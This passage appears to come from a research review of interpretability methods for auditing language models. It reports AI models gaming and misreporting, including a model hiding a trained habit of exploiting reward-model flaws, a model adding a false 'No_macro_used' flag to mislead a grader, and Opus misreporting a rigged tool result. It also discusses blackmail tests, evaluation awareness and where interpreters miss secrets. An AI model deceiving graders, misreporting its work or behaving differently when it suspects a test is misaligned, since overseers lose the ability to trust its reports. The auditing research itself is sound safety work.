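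Further training on differences can help too. The researchers rewarded the verbalizer for naming the secret words of six Taboo models and for solving analogies, then tested it on seven other Taboo models. On Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. On Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the verbalizer still missed words that the original NLA had almost never found. This training needs models with known secrets, so it makes the NLA more dependent on labels. It also rewards finding a single hidden word, which may not help with other kinds of secret.

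### An audit for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their NLA the harder task of helping an auditor explain a whole pattern of behaviour. The auditor examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the flaws of reward models. Reward models score a language model's replies during training, and the language model learns to write replies that score well.

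The target first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as favouring recipes that include chocolate and disfavouring responses that tell users to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and hide this. The chocolate is easy to notice in a conversation, but to pass the audit, the auditor had to find the common cause, which is that the target had learned to treat these preferences as flaws in reward models and exploit them.

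The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it lacked knowledge of the earlier research on this target. It could talk to the target and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the target's training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports. A report passed if it showed that the target had knowledge of the biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study or by citing internal evidence that the target labelled its own behaviour this way.

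Agents with an NLA found the cause even without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably managed this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions that attributed this to known reward-model biases. The NLA also raised the success rate for agents that could search all the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in either case. It revealed individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not what connected them.

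The NLA made no difference when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training. These agents searched for "reward model" and quickly found the Oxford documents. Agents with access to all the data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from later training and looked there. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause.

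This audit had several advantages that a real one might lack. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in the paper's main experiments, mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. An auditor without the earlier work might well have chosen the wrong layer and missed the cause. The researchers also changed the grading rubric to give credit for evidence from model internals. They checked the new grader against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, but they had tuned it on those reports.

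The NLA also started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study, though its training text never mentioned it. It could therefore have added the information itself, as the previous section explained. The difference between layers is some evidence against this, because the NLAs at both depths presumably started with the same knowledge, but only one produced explanations that mentioned reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training drew out the target's latent knowledge. That is enough for an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it doesn't show that the model's activations represented the study when it added the chocolate.

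### A behaviour nobody planted

The strongest evidence that interpreters are useful outside artificial tests comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to explain the switch, because the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

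In each of five conversations where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have confidently inferred that the user's native language was not English.

This suggested that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. Training on such examples would have taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language and reply in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples that fit.

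The researchers got the idea from the NLA, but the evidence for it came from the training data. This matters because Anthropic usually starts its NLAs from early versions of Claude. If the verbalizer had trained on the same faulty examples, it might have guessed the user's language itself, and the descriptions would look much the same. The faulty data would still be a real finding. To show that the data caused the behaviour, the researchers would have to remove it and retrain the model, which they don't report doing.

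Anthropic also used an NLA in the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. During training, one task prohibited macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). The model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's descriptions referred to someone grading the work and presented the variable as a way to mislead them. The model wrote none of this in its output. Any reader of the code could see that the variable was false, so the NLA added only a possible motive, which is much harder to check.

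### Secrets that an oracle learns to ignore

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the suspect model can make it worse at finding the secret. They made Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B for five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. They trained an activation oracle on each version's activations, using the same questions and answers every time, and compared these oracles with one trained on the original Qwen.

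The effect was clearest for models that had trained only on Taboo data and had learned to give helpful hints:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or a close clue |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at finding "leaf" but could still find "moon". This was true even when one target model was hiding both words. For models that had learned to refuse instead of giving hints, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

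This is probably because the "leaf" model represents its word nearly all the time, whatever the text is about. The oracle's training questions are about other things, such as whether a review is negative, so "leaf" is present in the activations but almost never part of the answer, and the oracle learns to ignore it. An ordinary oracle's training would not teach it to do this.

The information still reached the oracle. A probe on the oracle's late-layer activations could identify the secret word far more often than the 20% expected by chance. But when the researchers applied the logit lens to those activations, the word often ranked low. When they removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a few layers at a time, removing it from layers 18 to 23 restored the most probability to the right word. The failure therefore seems to arise where the oracle turns that information into an answer.

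The study used only one base model and five words, and a secret that is present less often might not have the same effect. The result is still a good reason to include an oracle trained on the original model in any audit. Blasi Núñez and colleagues probably avoided the problem because their extra training rewarded the verbalizer for naming the hidden words. The NLA in the reward-model audit doesn't seem to have developed the problem either, since it generally mentioned reward models more often as training went on.

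Some information may also be hard for any interpreter to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, which may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it. Similarly, Goel and colleagues' adapters could report a hidden topic but not the code that triggered it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this hasn't been a barrier in their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because an auditor who missed a secret for this reason might never find out.

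### Why silence is weak evidence

When an interpreter doesn't mention a secret, the model may not have one, the auditor may have chosen the wrong layer or token, or the interpreter may have learned to ignore the secret or described something more prominent. In one safety test, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Claude's writing than in the NLA's descriptions of 50 sampled tokens. The researchers could see what the NLA had missed because it was in the transcript.

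How much silence should reassure an auditor depends on how often the interpreter finds secrets that are there. Let $p$ be the auditor's initial estimate of the probability that a model has a certain kind of secret, and $s$ the probability that the interpreter would find it. If the interpreter never reports a secret that isn't there, the probability of a secret after it finds nothing is

$$P(\text{secret} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

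Suppose $p$ is 10%. If the activation oracle reports no secret, its 21% success rate on Taboo means the probability falls only to 8.1%. With the 94% success rate that Bersia and Gaintseva measured for the oracle trained on the original model, it falls to 0.7%. Both success rates are for secret words, and a real auditor doesn't know $s$ for the kind of secret that matters.

Attempts aren't independent, so repeating the test helps less than one might expect. Ten independent attempts, each with a 21% chance of success, would miss the secret only about 9% of the time. But Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that at tokens before the user's message, an NLA tended to name a given model's secret word either almost every time or almost never. When it almost never names the word, ten attempts are hardly better than one.

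An auditor could estimate $s$ by planting a similar secret in a copy of the suspect model and checking whether the interpreter finds it. If it doesn't, its failure to find a secret in the original is very weak evidence that there is none. If it does, the estimate of $s$ is probably too high, because a secret planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to read than one the model picked up in ordinary training.

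## How often does the interpreter invent things, and can a user tell?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on a passage about Korean historical records. One description wrongly named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, as a source mentioned in the passage. The error is typical because the country, period and kind of document are right, and only the specific detail is invented.

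In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner measured how often the interpreter invents things. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into checkable claims, compare each claim with the passage and sort the claims by how specific they were. They consider this judge generally reliable, though it sometimes put claims in the wrong category. Claims about the passage's theme were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named entities and 24% for details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage.

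### Signs that a claim is true

Repetition is one sign that a claim is true. The researchers had the interpreter describe the activation at each of the last ten tokens of a passage, then counted how often each claim in the final description also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so the researchers trust themes more than details, and trust a detail more if it recurs. However, neighbouring activations share a lot of information, so one misleading trace could cause the same error in several descriptions.

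The reconstructor offers another way to check for invented claims, because deleting a claim unrelated to the activation should barely affect the reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results for individual passages were noisy, so this is only a weak test of any one claim. Denamganaï also found that using NLA descriptions to identify the true account of an activation always worked when the alternatives were accounts of other activations, but worked only 56 to 64% of the time when they were fluent versions of the true account with a few falsified claims.

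These rates and signs all concern claims about the input text. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested can't be checked against any passage. Such claims could be false more or less often than claims about the text, and nobody has shown that repetition is as good a sign that they are true.

### Does training make it worse?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They had some reason to expect it to fall, since true claims help reconstruction more than false ones.

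Lek and colleagues got a worse result with the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model label each claim as supported by the passage, contradicted by it or unsupported. Across the four NLAs, 76 to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims took up more than half of the text. This standard is strict, because a correct statement about what the model expects to come next could count as unsupported.

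When they retrained NLAs on three open models, the share of such claims rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's much smaller run, the explanations also became less truthful. The Claude result may differ because of the models, the judges or the definition of a false claim, but no one has run the tests under the same conditions.

### Why a false detail can survive

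The standard reward depends only on reconstruction, so training can preserve a false detail that helps the reconstructor. For example, a wrong name might help if it resembles the right one.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about one model, Qwen3.6-27B, tries to measure how much reconstruction depends on the details in the NLA's descriptions. About 90% of the specific claims in those descriptions had no support in the input. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.072. The post concludes that reconstruction relies on the false details. But the replacements also removed true details, including quotations. Descriptions often quote the passage's last words correctly, and losing those words may account for much of the drop.

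The verbalizer also starts inventing things before the reconstruction reward has any effect. In Zhang and Turner's normal run, only about a fifth of claims were true after the warm start. Claude's summaries can include details that the activation doesn't contain, so the verbalizer can lower its training loss by guessing typical details. That would explain why so many inventions fit the theme, but none of these studies tests this directly.

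### Changing what the reward measures

Lek and colleagues' remedy is Flow-NLA, the variant described earlier that gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. The copy is $x = a h + b \epsilon$, where $h$ is the activation, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The reconstructor uses the description $z$ to estimate the noise, and the verbalizer's reward is higher when the estimate is closer:

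$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2} \int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x, \lambda, z) \rVert^2 \, d\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log \frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

The integral adds up the errors from $\lambda = -8$, where the copy is nearly all noise, to $\lambda = 8$, where it is nearly all activation. In the earlier example with four possible directions, the correct description "horizontal" received no reward under the standard method. With the integral, its reward is about $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than that of a description with no information.

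| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering classification questions about the passage, with changes of less than one percentage point. This is an improvement, but well over half of the claims are still unsupported. Lek and colleagues note that differences in how they ran the models make it harder to credit the improvement to the reward alone.

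Zhao and colleagues reward accuracy more directly. Their system, AVPO, described earlier, answers questions from a reconstruction of the passage. To train the reconstructing model, they sample eight reconstructions of each passage, score them, and use preference training to favor the better ones over the worse ones. They repeat this for up to six rounds.

The score gives a weight of 35% to questions about the gist, 35% to questions about details and 30% to matching names and numbers. The last part is an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of names and numbers in the reconstruction that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of those in the passage that it includes):

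$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the passage contains "Directors Guild", "Carl Reiner" and "2002", and the reconstruction contains only "Directors Guild" and "2004". Then $P = 1/2$, $R = 1/3$ and $F_1 = 0.4$. Leaving out "2004" would raise $P$ to 1 and $F_1$ to 0.5, so the reward is higher when the interpreter omits a detail than when it guesses wrong.

One test used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text that was not in the training data. AVPO invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87 to 99% for three interpreters trained to answer questions. But it gave the right name in only 3% of cases, compared with 1 to 9% for the others. AVPO mostly avoided errors by not giving a name.

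The improvement probably comes from reconstructing the passage before anyone asks a question, not from the preference training, because the same system invented names in only 6% of cases before that training. Preference training helped with the gist, but it lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same score the answering model got with no information about the patient. It also made the reconstructions much more repetitive.

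The forum post on NLA rewards proposes a simpler fix: adding to the reward the share of names and numbers in the description that also appear in the input. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. But the check counts only exact matches, so it may encourage the verbalizer to copy the input. Any reward for agreeing with the text carries some risk of this kind. For example, Bazzani and Mossing's reward made an NLA less sensitive to injected concepts.

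### The question can suggest an answer

An interpreter that is asked a question can base its answer on the question's wording as well as on the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer questions about activations, simple changes of wording raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. For instance, in a test of whether the model was deliberately underperforming for safety reasons, they could ask why the assistant gave its answer, or they could ask whether it did so out of ethical concern, which includes the auditor's suspected explanation in the question.

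An interpreter can also invent an explanation when the question doesn't suggest one. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, the interpreter produced an unrelated story about users choosing the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognize than those in NLA descriptions, because the interpreter can build a plausible answer around the question. They add that their simple training on a single narrow dataset probably made both problems worse.

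An open description can contain just as many false claims, but they are less likely to match the auditor's theory by chance. An unprompted mention can therefore be much stronger evidence than a yes to a direct question. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an auditor thinks that a model has inferred that its user speaks Russian. When asked directly, an interpreter might answer yes in 90% of cases where this is true and 45% of cases where it is false, so a yes is only twice as likely if the theory is true. An open description might mention Russian in only 30% of true cases but in 0.3% of false ones, so a mention is 100 times as likely if the theory is true. However, an open description will often leave out what the auditor wants to know.

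Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to yes/no questions whatever the activation contains. On a test for sycophancy, the original activation oracle had an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when the model was being sycophantic, and ranking the cases by that probability gave an AUC of 0.83. Rewording the question also changed the AUC less than it changed the accuracy.

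Bauer and colleagues think this largely explains the near-chance results in the earlier study of safety-relevant tasks. It can't fully explain the sycophancy result, because that study already used AUC to score sycophancy, though on only 20 prompts.

### Training a better oracle

Oracles can avoid obvious errors by giving vague answers. In the study of safety-relevant tasks, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce vagueness and invention with the four training changes described in earlier sections. They added questions about the target model's reasoning, trained context prediction on text the model itself had written, used activations from five neighbouring layers, and strengthened the injection.

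They measured the effect with AObench, a set of 11 tests they designed to be hard to pass by text inversion. Some tests require the oracle to report hidden information, such as a secret word, the answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, or whether the model is about to abandon a line of thought. Others check whether the oracle's answers are specific, free of invented details, and at least about the right subject. One oracle confused a problem about ice cubes with one about hen houses. Another test feeds the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers change.

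With all four changes, the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435 after correcting for chance, and the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The new questions at first seemed to make the oracle invent more. The researchers attribute this to the oracle making more specific claims, which a judge could find false. Adding the other changes then raised the score for avoiding invented or wrong answers from 68.8% to 84.6%. That score also includes tests such as predicting a number in a sum, so it doesn't mean that 84.6% of the claims are true.

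Bauer and colleagues describe their oracle as substantially more usable but only marginally more capable. It follows instructions better and gives answers that a user can check, but it still often invents things. When trained on narrow tasks, it matched linear probes but didn't significantly beat them. In one early run, a model trained with the preceding text in place of the activations did about as well as the oracle, though the researchers aren't confident enough in this result to treat it as strong evidence.

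Giving the oracle activations from more tokens also made it invent less, roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Reinforcement learning was less successful, improving some scores and lowering others. The main obstacle was that a language model judge couldn't reliably distinguish good answers from bad, even with explicit criteria. An auditor who uses a language model to filter an oracle's answers is likely to have the same problem.

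### Measuring the oracle's confidence

An oracle doesn't indicate how likely its answer is to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to estimate this likelihood on four oracles with 8 to 27 billion weights, using the secret-word test described earlier. It tested each method on each oracle with 6,000 samples, one for every combination of 20 secret words, 100 messages to the target model and three questions for the oracle.

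The simplest method is to ask the oracle for its confidence from 0 to 100. A second has it choose from five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and uses the probability it assigns to "very high". A third uses the probability of the answer itself. A fourth samples twenty answers and measures how often they agree. A fifth has the oracle score each word on a list of candidates.

If an auditor asks the same question 20 times, with some randomness in the sampling, and gets "blue" 15 times, "secret" three times and "sky" twice, the answer is "blue". The confidence is the level of agreement, $15/20 = 75\%$. In two real samples from a model hiding the word "blue", agreement was 75% for a correct answer and 10% for an incorrect one. When asked to state its confidence as a number, the oracle gave 100 both times.

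| Method | Correct answers | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score listed candidates | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement over twenty samples | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Ask for a number | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

The ranges cover the four oracles, and agreement was measured at the default sampling temperature of 1. The AUC here measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if 60% of the answers with a confidence of 75% are right, their gap is 0.15.

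Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gives no useful signal. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues think the oracles inherited chat models' tendency to report high confidence whether or not they are right. The probabilities of the five confidence labels contain some information about whether an answer is right, even though "very high" is nearly always the most likely label.

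Listing the candidates works best, partly because it rules out generic answers. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.40, "blue" 0.12 and the other 19 candidates 0.03 in total. In free text, its most likely answer is "secret", which is useless. Among the candidates, "blue" has a probability of $0.12/(0.12 + 0.03) = 80\%$. On two of the oracles, this method more than doubled the number of correct answers, so an oracle may rank the right word above the other candidates even when it writes something else. But the method always chooses a word from the list, so its answer will be wrong if the real secret isn't there.

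Without a list, agreement among sampled answers gives the most reliable measure of confidence. Raising the sampling temperature makes the answers vary more, which lowers agreement. An auditor with a few known cases can therefore adjust the temperature until average agreement matches the share of correct answers; five known secret words were enough. With more labelled examples, an auditor can rescale the probability of a single answer and get similar results from one sample instead of twenty.

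In Bauer and colleagues' version of the secret-word test, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. By these figures, the filter also discarded about three-fifths of the correct answers.

Real audits are harder because the auditor usually has neither a list of possible secrets nor known cases for comparison. Torrielli and colleagues suggest using agreement or the answer's probability to choose which answers to check by hand first. Agreement measures how consistent an oracle is, so it can't expose an error that the oracle makes every time. The oracle that kept answering "10" or "12" to arithmetic problems could have scored highly on agreement even though its answers didn't depend on the sums. Agreement is also harder to measure for longer answers, because someone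 has to decide whether two differently worded explanations agree. This study tested only single-word answers.

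## Do the explanations state what the activation actually does?

An explanation can describe every detail of the input correctly and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a model is writing to a rejected job applicant, and an interpreter describes one activation as "apologetic words such as 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model has decided to soften bad news". A reader could take this description as evidence for several claims, some much stronger than others.

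The weakest claim is that the description fits this activation better than it fits others. A stronger claim is that the activation contains the stated information, such as the fact that the news is bad, and that some method could recover it. The strongest is that the model uses the information as described, so that removing it would stop the model from softening its reply.

This description could easily identify the activation and still be wrong about what the model does. The apologetic words alone would distinguish the activation from most others. The activation may also contain the fact that the news is bad, because the user mentioned it. But suppose the user pasted in a template that begins with "Unfortunately", and the model is just copying it. Then the model hasn't decided to soften anything, and removing the information about bad news wouldn't change its output.

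### What a good reconstruction supports

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use much the same description to argue that reconstruction, the test used to train an NLA, supports only the weakest claim. They split the description into an identifying clause (the apologetic words) and a characterizing clause (the decision to soften bad news). The reward for a description $z$ depends only on how close the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}(z)$ comes to the activation $h$, not on whether the description is true. If the identifying clause already gives the reconstructor what it needs, deleting the characterizing clause doesn't lower the reward. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, lowers the reward only if the new wording moves the rebuilt vector farther from $h$.

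Chalnev's results in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* fit this argument. According to Denamganaï, the descriptions retrieved the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, equivalent to ten yes/no answers, so a description can do it even if many of its details are wrong. "Sarah gives away marbles" is a poor description of a problem about Alice and her apples, but it may well be the closest match among a thousand passages. Chalnev took the retrieval result mostly as a sign that the round trip was working rather than that the descriptions were good.

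Denamganaï compared true and falsified descriptions using one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and the test picked the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. When the falsified description changed a single claim, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", the test picked the original only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval was 47 to 73%, which includes chance.

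Some geometry explains why one false claim matters so little. The reconstructor typically missed the true activation by about 22 degrees to begin with. Changing one token turned the rebuilt vector by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For angles this small, one can roughly combine the two using Pythagoras:

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

The error grows by 0.06 degrees, the same as the average Denamganaï measured for the one-claim rivals. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

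The 60.2% is hard to interpret, however, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's own description is true, while Lek and colleagues found that most claims in the released NLAs' descriptions have no support in the passage. If the original claim was already false, the rival only replaces it with another false claim, and the original should win about half the time. If a fifth of the original claims had been true and had won every comparison, the originals would still have won only $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$ overall. The result therefore can't show whether the reconstructor is nearly insensitive to truth or was rarely given a true claim. It also covers only claims about the conversation, not about the model's plans or reasons.

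Reconstruction provides some evidence about what an activation contains. If a description that mentions a rabbit gives a better reconstruction than the same description with a mouse, the activation probably holds something closer to "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA's claims generally agreed with the sparse autoencoder features active at the same tokens, although the features were often too broad to confirm specific claims. But a high overall reconstruction score is weak evidence that an explanation is true, because in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one. None of this evidence shows what later layers do with the information.

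### Editing an explanation and steering with the difference

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the output. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not been reaching Austin through Texas, the replacement probably would not have produced that answer.

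With an NLA, researchers can write such an intervention in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot, which the model must finish after the line ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each version, and they added the difference to the model's real activation at that token:

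$$d = \hat{h}(z_{\text{edit}}) - \hat{h}(z_{\text{orig}}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha \, \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation, however small the original difference was. At that strength and above, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", about equally often. The researchers describe the steering as successful about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

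The result shows that changing the activation at the line break can change the rhyme, and that the reconstructor can translate an edit in English into roughly the intended change in behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned on "rabbit" at that point. The edited description contained both "mouse" and "house", so the added vector may simply have made those words more likely. The reconstructor might also be able to produce a vector that leads to "mouse" even where the model had no plan. A useful control would be to add the same vector at tokens whose descriptions don't mention a rhyme.

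The researchers also tried direct patching, replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description and scaled to the original length. This did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, it consistently produced "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that in Opus the plan may matter most at a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be poorly reconstructed. In the first two cases, the description could be accurate about the activation and still reveal little about what produces the rhyme.

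Another experiment used an edit that did not name the desired output. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model's activations represented the reward and the possibility of an alignment test, and that the choice between an odd and an even answer was not yet settled.

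The researchers edited descriptions of a single token, the formula's closing bracket, so that even numbers were described as penalized instead of rewarded. They averaged the edits from five descriptions into one vector and added it at that token. Odd answers were more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

Here the added vector can't have worked just by making the model more likely to output a word from the edit, because words such as "penalty" are not odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures a belief that the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation that is enough to explain the result, in which the vector acts like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the state at this token affects the choice, but not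 whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

The share of even answers also depended heavily on the size of the reward in the formula and on small details of the prompt. The researchers report that the experiment appears impossible to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

### A tool result that the model ignored

A check that uses neither half of the NLA avoids the problem with the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had such a check for a case in which Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. The user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

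The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where Opus misreported the tool's output, so the researchers think the model registered the mismatch as it wrote the answer and had not planned to deceive.

The researchers then built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to the tool's 492, but more strongly to this earlier result.

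This is better evidence of use than the steering experiments, because the graph did not depend on the NLA and could have contradicted it. But a graph only estimates causes, so replacing the "ends with 91" feature and checking whether the answer changes, as in the Texas experiment, would be a firmer test. The graph also supports only the part of the explanation about where 491 came from, because features for the last digits of a number can't show whether the model was aware of misreporting the result.

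### A belief that nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that auditors lack such checks where they most need them. Researchers can trace an arithmetic answer, but when a description says that a model believes it is being tested, they have no known answer to compare it with. This belief matters because a model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

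In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one of the NLA's descriptions included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, the researchers had the NLA describe 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. They then varied conditions that ought to affect the model's belief that it was being evaluated, and checked whether the measure changed as expected.

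They first compared 16 evaluations with 50 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The measure flagged two of the 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's output never expressed any suspicion.

The researchers also steered the model with vectors made by comparing two similar prompts, only one of which told the model it was being tested. Steering towards testing raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a bare chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences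 were small enough to be noise.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld argue that this could be a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting, which would respond in the same way as a belief about being tested. Some of the descriptions that the judge counted as aware support their argument. One was "Consistent with swebench task format", and another mentioned the question conventions of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. A model can recognize an exam question without concluding that it is being tested, since students also paste exam questions into chatbots.

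The steering experiment shows that the NLA can report the idea of testing when researchers add it to the activations. This is weaker evidence about how the NLA reads activations they didn't change. None of the three comparisons measures whether suspecting a test affected what Opus did. In the Kyle transcript, Opus might have declined to blackmail him whether or not it suspected a test.

The percentages are also not calibrated, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, and depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. Suppose that each description independently has a probability $r$ of mentioning an evaluation. The share of transcripts flagged is then

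$$F = 1 - (1 - r)^{50}$$

A result of 20% corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.45%, or one description in 225. With 200 tokens per transcript instead of 50, the same model would score 59% on the same prompts. On the blackmail test, the measure missed suspicion that the model had stated outright. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement did not mention it. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

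Asking the model afterwards would be simpler, but the question may prompt it to connect clues that it hadn't connected while answering. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. We can't tell from these figures how often Opus 4.6 recognized a test at the time without saying so.

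### A model trained to mark suspected tests

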